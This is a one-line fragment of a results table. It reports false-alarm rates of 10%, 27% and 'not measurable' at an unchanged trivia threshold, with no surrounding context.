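| False alarms at the unchanged trivia threshold | 10% | 27% | not measurable |
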